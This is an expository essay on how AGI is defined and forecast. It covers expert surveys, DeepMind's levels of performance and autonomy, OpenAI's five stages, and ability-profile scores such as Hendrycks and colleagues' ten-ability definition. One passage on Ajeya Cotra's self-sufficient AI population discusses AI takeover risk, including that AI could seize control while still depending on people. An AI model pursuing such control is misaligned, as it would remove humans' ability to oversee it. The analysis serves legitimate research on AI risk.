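The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses narrower wording. The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). It defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. It is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as people improve.

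In April and May 2026, the median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. Panelists estimated the probability of this before giving a year, and their median estimate was 80%.

A forecaster who gave exactly the experts' median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% of 50%, or 40%. Her estimate would reach 50% when the conditional probability reached 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures of 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. A straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. Combining medians like this is only approximate, but a headline that gives 2050 as the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI is about seven years too early.

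The event being forecast also includes the panel's agreement, which makes this a social benchmark. A panelist who expects her colleagues to be stubborn should give a later date than one who expects the same technology but more open-minded colleagues. Such questions are easy to misreport, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising its account of an earlier question.

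Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, report much earlier dates for a different event. In Anthropic's surveys, 91% of responding staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This doesn't contradict the panel's forecast of 2050. In the earlier example of an AI with ten abilities, one rule required only the best ability to reach human level, and another required all ten to. A Nobel-level discovery is close to the first rule, since excellence in one part of one science could be enough, while the panel's definition is close to the second, since a single profession that AI is slow to master can delay the date.

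The difference between Anthropic's staff and the public is harder to explain by wording, since both groups were asked about the same discovery. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026 about technical feasibility, not adoption. The public could answer "don't know", which the analysis excluded, while staff could only skip a question. A repeat in September put the public's figure at 44%. None of this comes close to explaining the 52-point gap, although the two groups may understand "Nobel-level" differently.

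Another of the survey's comparisons is harder to interpret because respondents answered about their own jobs, which differ. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, on average, and employed US adults expected 28%. A programmer and a nurse could give those two figures while agreeing completely about AI.

Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work expect higher unemployment, and the relationship is very similar. The staff seem to have different expectations of AI from the other group, but much the same view of how it would affect jobs.

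### AI that could survive without people

Ajeya Cotra proposes replacing AGI as a forecasting target with a much more demanding milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. In early 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defined this as a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots, factories and power plants, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, make chips from it, build new data centers, and eventually invent replacements for whatever ran out. Toner had suggested a similar milestone as one of several to use in place of "AGI".

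Cotra works on whether AI could take over the world, and her target, an AI civilization that runs its own mines, bears directly on that risk. AI systems that still needed people to run the power plants would destroy themselves by killing everyone. She also thinks that phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" are so abstract that readers interpret them in very different ways without noticing. Her own target is concrete enough that people are unlikely to think a chatbot meets it.

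Cotra's target depends on deployment as well as ability. Even if AI could run every power plant, people might still be running them, and the AI systems might then fail if those people died. Cotra considers the dependence on deployment an advantage because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production within about two years of being able to. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably expect the factories to take much longer, so the forecast would at least make that disagreement explicit.

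Cotra admits that there will probably be an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining people are. A worse problem is that the definition describes what would happen after everyone died. Engineers could test parts of it, for instance by running a mine without staff for a year, but no one could observe the whole event. Self-sufficiency would also be a poor warning sign. Cotra notes that AI could take control while still depending on people for physical work, and that safety measures shouldn't wait until that dependence ends.

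### What concrete questions do to disagreement

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population could exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Her date is more than a decade earlier than the panel's, even though her event requires robots, factories and new science, while the panel's requires only non-physical work. Differences in wording usually explain why a harder event gets a later date, but they can't explain why this one gets an earlier date, so Cotra and the median expert must disagree about how fast AI will improve or spread.

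She thinks the purpose of a good forecasting question is to expose such disagreements, and the evidence suggests that this is mostly what concrete questions do. The questions in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* were precisely worded, but Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts still accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

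Groups' forecasts agree more when the event is near as well as concrete. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to predict the longest software task AI could finish with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. All three medians were between 3 and 3.5 hours, and a new model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The groups differed more on when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, with medians of 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively.

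The main advantage of a concrete question is that people can find out they were wrong, which they can't do if they forecast "AGI" without defining it. In 2023, the researchers in the survey by Grace and colleagues gave AI a 50% chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. In 2025, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Mathematicians can establish whether and when someone has solved one of these problems, so anyone can compare the date with both forecasts.

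Most published forecasts are still hard to compare. When FutureSearch charted how well-known forecasters had changed their minds, it needed one definition for all of them. It chose the point at which most purely cognitive labor can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than humans offer. The chart's author conceded that this was "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasters.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts an "Automated Coder" instead of AGI, partly from the trend in the length of tasks that AI can finish. An AI qualifies if the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The definition rests on a choice a company could face, rather than on an argument about intelligence. Outsiders would still have trouble checking whether an AI qualifies, because a company can keep both its engineers and its AI and never reveal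 which it would give up.

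## Levels in place of a single line: the Google DeepMind and OpenAI scales

A forecast of AGI needs a single event to date, but a description of how far AI has come can use a scale with several levels. Eight researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed one in 2023. Their scale, published as *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), rates systems by the range of tasks they can do and how well they do them compared with people. OpenAI's scale, introduced in 2024, ranks systems by the kind of work they do.

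### Six principles and a grid

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and concluded that a good definition should follow six principles:

- describe what a system can do, not how it does it, so that it need not think like a person or be conscious
- include both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them)
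- require cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones
- depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it
- use tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically
- describe a path to AGI, not a single endpoint

The principle about deployment would rule out Cotra's self-sufficient AI population as a definition of AGI, because someone would have to build the mines and factories first. The demand for a path matters most to the dispute over AGI as a destination, and it led the researchers to this grid:

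| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems, as of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None |
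| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. From Level 2 up, the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so for writing English it includes only people who are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023, the researchers judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, which made the chatbots Emerging AGI overall. The latest revision of the paper, from September 2025, uses the new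 name for Level 4 but still describes the chatbots of 2023.

The grid lets people who define AGI differently agree about a particular system. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say that AGI arrived in 2023, they are talking about Emerging AGI. Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, best matches Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues place the OpenAI charter's definition nearer to Exceptional AGI. That is debatable because the charter doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, and a system that outperformed the typical worker at most paid work could still be only Competent.

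### Autonomy on a separate scale

The paper's other scale describes how people and AI divide the work.

| Autonomy | Division of work | Example | Ability likely to make it practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Summarizing documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
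| 3: Collaborator | A person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: Expert | AI leads and a person gives guidance | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | AI works fully autonomously | A personal assistant that needs no supervision | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people decide how much to allow. Even if cars could drive themselves anywhere, a driving instructor would still want one that needs a driver. Morris and colleagues keep the two scales separate because risk depends on both ability and autonomy. People may trust an AI's summary of a document too readily, while a system acting alone might pursue the wrong goal for days before anyone checked. Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability from power for much the same reason. If a single scale combined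 ability and autonomy, a company could lower its system's rating by making it ask for approval, even if its ability stayed the same.

The pairing of autonomy with ability has held up less well. Anthropic's research agents weren't fully autonomous, but they did far more than a consultant that answers when asked. Yet few people would have called their underlying model Expert AGI. The paper partly allows for this, since it says uneven systems may be given more autonomy at the tasks they are good at.

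### Where a late-2026 system belongs

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the grid. With OpenAI's adapter, it beat the human baseline on almost every level of ARC-AGI-3, so it was at least Competent at learning small new games. Its result on office workflows is harder to place on the grid because the score doesn't show how skilled office workers would do. Other tests often have the same gap. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), in which DeepMind proposes a framework of cognitive abilities, calls the grid's levels a first step and says that existing tests "lack robust comparisons to human performance".

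Better data would not settle Astra's level, because the answer also depends on how many tasks count as "most". Suppose testers agree on 100 tasks and a system performs as follows:

| Performance compared with skilled adults | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| 99th percentile or above | 30 |
| 90th to 99th | 25 |
| 50th to 90th | 25 |
| Below the 50th, but better than an unskilled person | 20 |

The system reaches the 90th percentile on 55 of the 100 tasks, so it is Expert AGI if "most" means more than half. If "most" means 80%, it is Competent AGI, because it reaches the 50th percentile on 80 tasks. If "most" means 90%, it is only Emerging AGI. Changing the list of tasks can also change the level. If the testers dropped the 20 tasks on which the system does worst, it would be Competent even under a rule that required the 50th percentile on every task.

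The comparison group matters as much. Suppose only 1% of adults can write proofs that a computer can check. A system that outperforms just a tenth of those people is far from Competent under the grid's rule. But it outperforms 99.1% of all adults, so comparing it with everyone would make it Exceptional.

Percentile thresholds are also surprisingly hard to meet on easy tasks. If 60% of adults count the coffee mugs correctly in all of 20 pictures, a system that gets 19 right does worse than those 60%, so it is not Competent at counting mugs even though it is 95% accurate. This may be the right result, because people rely on one another not to make such mistakes, but it means that a low rate of silly errors can keep a system from being Competent at many tasks.

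Astra would probably be at least Competent AGI if the task list were mainly writing, programming and mathematics and the rule required a simple majority. If the list gave more weight to vision and long office workflows and the rule required 90%, it would probably be Emerging AGI, like the ChatGPT of 2023. A level that could include both systems is too broad to be much use in comparing them. It would be better for developers to publish the mixture of levels a system reaches on different tasks, as Morris and colleagues suggest.

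Developers would also have to specify the conditions. The paper estimates that DALL-E 2 was Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent in practice, because most people didn't know how to write good prompts for it. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 present the same problem, because they depended heavily on the harness.

Legg told the Financial Times in September 2026 that it was too early to announce AGI and that, in his view, Astra did not even meet OpenAI's definition, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

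### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI showed its scale to employees on July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeats the company's descriptions, and PYMNTS adds details from the same report.

| Stage | Description | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI that can converse | |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem solving | As good as a person with a doctorate |
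| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can act for a user for several days |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | |

OpenAI told staff that it was at the first stage and "on the cusp" of the second. Axios worried that the company might only be replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI.

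DeepMind's levels measure how well a system does a task, whereas OpenAI's stages describe roles. A system at the 90th percentile has necessarily passed the 50th, so no system can skip a level of performance, but it can fill a later role without filling an earlier one. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has aided scientific discovery for years but can't hold a conversation, so it fits stage 4 without fitting stage 1. The roles also don't specify how well a system must perform them, so a program that takes actions for its user fits that role even if it books the wrong flights.

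The stages combine ability with autonomy too. Acting for several days requires skill, but it also requires someone to grant access and stop supervising. A company with a system capable of stage 3 could therefore appear to be at stage 2 because it was being careful.

By late 2026, AI had done work that fit each of the first four descriptions, including a proof that advanced the Navier–Stokes problem. Whether it has reached stage 5 depends on the kind of organization, since a team of AI agents might run a small translation agency long before it could run a hospital.

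Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that OpenAI's scale doesn't mark where AGI begins. Altman gave a partial answer at OpenAI's 2024 developer conference, in a session transcribed by Latent Space. He said the company used levels because "the word AGI has become so overloaded". He expected that most people would not call a stage 3 system AGI, though some might, and said that speeding up scientific discovery was, for him, a very important part of having AGI. That suggests a line somewhere around stage 4. He also thought that people looking back would probably disagree about when AI reached AGI, but that a system much better at AI research than all of OpenAI would feel like "some sort of important discontinuity".

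### What OpenAI has done with the scale since

On July 23, 2024, OpenAI called the levels "a work in progress" and promised to share more soon, according to Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024). That September, Altman said the o1 model was taking the company to the beginning of the second level, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024). By the developer conference, he said OpenAI had "clearly" reached it. As evidence, he said o1 was very smart and could do impressive programming tasks in Python, but he did not cite a stated test that it had passed. OpenAI therefore both designed the scale and announced its own position on it.

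In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a very different way to track progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gave the correct token a probability of one half every time, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

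OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's value as about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's source code. If that is a natural logarithm, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

Using perplexity avoids arguments about what counts as an agent or an innovator, and it shows small improvements between stages. But other companies can't reproduce a figure that depends on OpenAI's private code, and figures aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into different tokens. A shared measure would need a shared text and a common unit.

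Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They back perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ" but, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, don't say what the first limit should be. Someone would still have to work out how large an advantage over people a given perplexity represents.

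### The comparison with self-driving cars

Morris and colleagues modeled their levels on the engineering association SAE International's levels of driving automation, and Axios saw a resemblance between those driving levels and OpenAI's scale too. At Level 2, a car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself under some conditions, but a person must take over when alerted. At Level 4, nobody needs to take over within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and at Level 5 the car can drive itself without such limits.

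These levels made it clear who has to watch the road. Lawmakers can write different rules for a driver who must supervise and a passenger who may sleep, whatever the manufacturer calls its product. Morris and colleagues say the levels made discussions of policy and progress clearer.

But numbering the levels from 0 to 5 makes them look like steps that every manufacturer must take in order. Waymo put driverless Level 4 taxis on the streets of a few cities without first selling a Level 3 car. The numbers are also easy to mistake for a ranking of technical difficulty. A Level 4 shuttle that follows one quiet route at walking speed may be much easier to build than a Level 2 car that can handle any highway. The levels also don't measure how safely a car drives.

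The analogy with driving levels fits DeepMind's autonomy scale much better than its grid, because both the driving levels and the autonomy scale describe how a person and a machine divide the work. The grid measures skill, and Morris and colleagues would class a Level 5 car as Exceptional or Superhuman narrow AI. Driving is also a single activity, and a description of a Level 4 car has to include where and when it can drive itself. "Competent AGI" would be equally informative if it came with a list of the tasks the system could do.

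### What the grid leaves open

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such list, and they chose not to propose a benchmark. They think designing one is too complex for a single group and should involve other organizations and disciplines. Because nobody can list every task a general system might do, they want a "living benchmark" with a procedure for agreeing on new tasks. The procedure would also help with saturation, since testers could add harder tasks as systems improved. But scores from different years would be hard to compare unless older systems also took the new tests.

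They are less consistent about what "most" means. They suggest treating a system as general at a given level once it passes "the majority" of such a benchmark, including newly added tasks. They then say the required share will probably be very high but below 100%, and leave the exact figure as an open research question. Their reason for accepting less than 100%, that no person is good at everything either, is sensible. But a bare majority and 90% are very different requirements, and in the example of 100 tasks they are two levels apart.

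Morris and colleagues don't believe that progress follows a single order, though another objection to levels is that they imply one. They expect uneven abilities and changes of pace, and warn that a system might acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A single rating would hide that combination, which is another reason to publish ratings for separate tasks.

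The grid also has several levels of performance but only two of generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that these levels depend on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied the tasks are. Having five levels is an improvement, because a system that handles half of all office work is neither narrow nor fully general. But someone still has to decide how to count tasks, since writing a letter and writing a legal brief could be one task or two.

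*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets much more exact rules. Its first level above fixed automation requires, among other things, that a system use at least three tools with a success rate of at least 60% when conditions change mildly. The next level requires the system to keep improving in at least one domain for seven days in a row. Such rules make a rating easier to check, but they don't justify the choice of 60% or seven days.

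DeepMind would also have a lot of influence over any official use of its grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the grid with stating openly how it treats autonomy and generality, but finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels. The choice of tests and the certification of results also remain tied to DeepMind. So far little depends on the ratings. DeepMind's paper associates Expert AGI with job losses and the top two levels with extreme risks, but reaching a level doesn't oblige anyone to act, whereas reaching one in a company's safety framework is supposed to.

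### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

DeepMind has used the grid to decide what to prepare for. Its 2025 paper on AGI safety, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, concentrates on Exceptional AGI, the paper's new name for Level 4. A rough level works well for this purpose because engineers planning safeguards need to know approximately how capable a system to expect, and it matters little whether a particular model falls just above or below the line.

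Legg now uses a simpler scale. In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he distinguished minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence. As summarized in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, and full AGI can achieve everything human minds can, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, a forecast he repeated after Astra's launch, and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

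He also proposed a test. A system would have to pass a broad set of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to its inner workings would spend months looking for weaknesses. If they found none, the system would count as AGI. Because the test looks for exceptions instead of requiring success at "most tasks", nobody has to choose a percentage. It is easier than Competent AGI in that it requires only what ordinary people can do, not the median skill of specialists, but it is much harder overall to satisfy in one respect, since Competent AGI allows failure at some tasks. The models that miscounted mugs in *Humanity's First Exam* would fail Legg's test for that alone, even if they had proved many theorems.

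The test can rule out minimal AGI more easily than it can confirm it. A system fails if the teams find one weakness, but if they find none, they may only have been unlucky or had too little time. Two teams of different skill could reach opposite verdicts on the same system, so the rules would have to specify who searches and for how long.

The definition of superintelligence has also shifted. In the grid, a superintelligent system outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. DeepMind's 2026 report *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg co-wrote, requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts who have worked together for ten years, in almost every field, according to Wallstreetcn's *谷歌DeepMind重磅报告：从AGI到ASI,世界可能进入"连续爆炸"时代*. Outperforming every individual human would not be enough to meet this standard.

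## Scoring a profile of abilities

DeepMind's grid of levels needs a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues left for others to write. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases its list on human intelligence tests. It uses the abilities of a well-educated adult as the standard and scores each AI system from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence mostly without drawing on research into testing it in people, although psychologists already had a definition.

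### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

That definition comes from patterns in test scores. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor general intelligence, or *g*. Scores on some tests, such as vocabulary and general knowledge, are especially closely correlated, and each cluster of tests indicates a broad ability. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, the broad abilities below it and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory.

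Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score. They left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors and limbs. They also left out specialized professional skills, so the score doesn't predict which jobs AI will automate.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
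| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a story read yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
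| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The standard is higher than "well-educated" suggests, because a score of 100% requires mastering everything on the list. A well-educated person who can't keep a beat, for example, would lose a point for rhythm.

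GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing. It scored zero for long-term memory storage, which covers linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of a story and recalling something word for word after a delay. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to learn the context again in every interaction. GPT-5 also lost four of the ten points for retrieval, the ability to use what it already knows, because it often invented facts.

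Developers can work around both weaknesses by pasting a long history into the prompt, so that the model doesn't need to remember it, or by letting the model look facts up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a brittle illusion of generality. They argue that long prompts take a lot of computation and won't scale to work that needs weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer a memory that keeps adjusting the model itself.

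This seems too strict as a general rule, since people who keep diaries aren't said to have an illusion of memory. But a diary helps only someone who knows what to write down and when to look, which testers can check by asking an unannounced question a week later. If a system with a file of notes answers as well as a person would, its memory works for that purpose, however its developers built it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds a related ambiguity in the definition, which doesn't state whether a system has to use its abilities unprompted or only when asked.

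### What newer models would score

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still takes its AI scores from the 2025 table by Hendrycks and colleagues. These scores are probably too low for current systems, but the formula limits how much some of the best-known advances could add. Hendrycks and colleagues place the skills behind the ARC-AGI tests under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven points out of ten. GPT-6 Astra's rise to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore add at most three points. AI's progress on the Navier–Stokes problem would add nothing, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

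Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. The errors that Kelly and colleagues found in November 2026 suggest that at least some leading models still score below 100%, since the visual tasks include counting the people in a picture.

### The trouble with averages

All ten abilities have equal weight, so the total is their average. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and zero on the tenth gets a total of 90%, which sounds nearly finished. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example, with long-term memory storage as the missing ability, and warn that such a system would be severely limited. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

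In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) argues for a formula in which strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. People's abilities depend on each other (reasoning, for example, relies on working memory), and a machine with one failed part may not run at all.

He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. He raises every score to the power *p*, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/*p*. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. For a system with two abilities, scored at 90% and 10%, the three averages are 50%, 30% and 18%.

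Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1 to get a single score. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with 27% and 58% for his ordinary averages. (His total for GPT-5 is a point higher than the published 57%.)

He supports his score by noting that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro got on ARC-AGI-2, and that GPT-4's 7% is close to the 6% it got on a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak support because these are percentages of different things. Astra has since reached 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but that result alone doesn't show that its abilities are 95% balanced.

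The geometric mean is also zero whenever any single ability scores zero. A system with nine abilities at 100% and one at 0% gets the same score as a system that can't do anything. If the missing ability improves from 0% to 1%, the geometric mean jumps to 63%, while the ordinary average rises by 0.1 percentage points. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a true geometric mean of zero, so that measure shows no progress between them.

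A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth of human level. That gives GPT-5 a score of 16%, but the result depends heavily on the floor, which nobody has measured. A floor of 1% of human level would have given about 39%, and a floor of one billionth about 8%.

The overall score also depends on how the abilities are divided. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* lists long-term storage and retrieval as one Cattell-Horn-Carroll ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two. If we merge the two and average their scores, GPT-5 gets 20% for long-term memory and no longer has a zero on any ability. Across the nine remaining abilities, its ordinary average rises by four points to 61%, while its geometric mean rises from zero to 54%.

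The opposite change, dividing abilities more finely, exposes more zeros. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within each ability, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70% to 19%, mostly because it scored zero on adapting to feedback, which has only a tenth of that ability's weight.

The choice of average affects how far a system appears to be from AGI, but not when it becomes AGI under this definition, because all of these averages reach 100% only when every ability does. The ordinary average is the better record of progress because every improvement raises it and it doesn't jump when one score rises above zero. It needs the lowest score beside it, as in "57%, with long-term memory storage at 0%", which is short enough for a headline and much harder to misread than either 57% or 24% alone.

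How much a weakness matters also depends on the job. A system that forgets everything overnight can translate a letter, but it can't look after a client for six months. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates AI systems' abilities on eight dimensions and combines them using a "soft-min", a smoothed version of the minimum in which the weakest abilities count most. The systems it covers were generally strongest in factual knowledge, language and social cognition. Their weakest abilities included planning actions and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. For an employer, penalizing a weakness makes sense only when the task needs that ability.

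### A co-author's reservations

Gary Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others and published his doubts about it as soon as it came out. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, he calls the paper's reliance on benchmarks a weakness, since developers can game them, and describes some of its decisions, including the weights, as fairly arbitrary. He wanted researchers to keep replacing the tests with better ones and hoped the paper wouldn't "accidentally enshrine" what people understood about intelligence in 2025.

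He signed because he supported the attempt to describe a mind with human flexibility, and because he thought the main alternative was worse. He argues that definitions based on profit or lost jobs confuse thinking with capital and wages.

The paper partly addresses the worry about gaming by defining tasks and treating particular datasets as examples. An evaluator can rephrase the questions, write new ones or use whatever tests are best at the time, and anyone can grade a system and publish the result. This flexibility protects the definition from saturation better than a fixed exam would, but it makes scores harder to compare. If one evaluator gives a 2027 model 80% on new questions and another would have given it 72%, part of the measured gain over GPT-5's 57% depends on who did the grading.

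Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable. If we double one ability's weight to 20% and shrink the other nine equally, GPT-5's total becomes 62% when that ability is mathematics and 51% when it is long-term memory storage. This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentage, but no set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten abilities.

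Marcus's reservations about the paper also partly weaken Forrester's complaint that Marcus had helped define AGI and then judged Astra by a different list. Marcus had written that he was "in no way committed to the particulars" of the paper. But he endorsed its general standard, so the complaint still has some force.

### DeepMind's comparison with a sample of people

A deeper objection is that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory may not fit machines. It describes how ability scores vary among people, and abilities are much less correlated in language models than in people.

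*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, DeepMind's March 2026 framework, accepts that some human abilities may not matter for machines and that machines will have abilities people lack. Language models, for instance, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. DeepMind still starts from people because they are the known example of general intelligence. It draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to list their abilities, but expects to revise the list.

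Eight of the ten faculties on the list are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. DeepMind leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware and networks, and recommends measuring it separately.

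To evaluate a system, researchers would give it many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that an independent party has checked. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a high school education. The system's score for each faculty is the percentage of those adults it outperforms. For specialized tasks, this standard is easier to meet than that of the Levels of AGI grid, which compares systems with skilled people.

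DeepMind does not add the ten results together, so it does not have to weigh memory against mathematics. But someone still has to decide how much each task counts when combining scores within a faculty.

In DeepMind's view, a system that falls below the median person in any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real work. One that beats the median in all ten faculties should do well in many settings. Most people would not meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them, though the real share is higher because human abilities are correlated. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but DeepMind would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

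DeepMind also disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about workarounds. It would test the whole system, including built-in tools, and would judge memory by how well the system keeps track of information, however it does so. With tools, some tests no longer measure what they were meant to, since a system that can search the web will do well on a history quiz without remembering any history. DeepMind therefore wants to decide which tools to allow on each test and give human test-takers the same ones.

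### What came of the plan

DeepMind found large gaps in the existing tests, and many of the good tests were public, so models might have trained on the answers. It announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* with a $200,000 contest on the data science site Kaggle. Entrants had a month to design tests for the five faculties with the worst coverage: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

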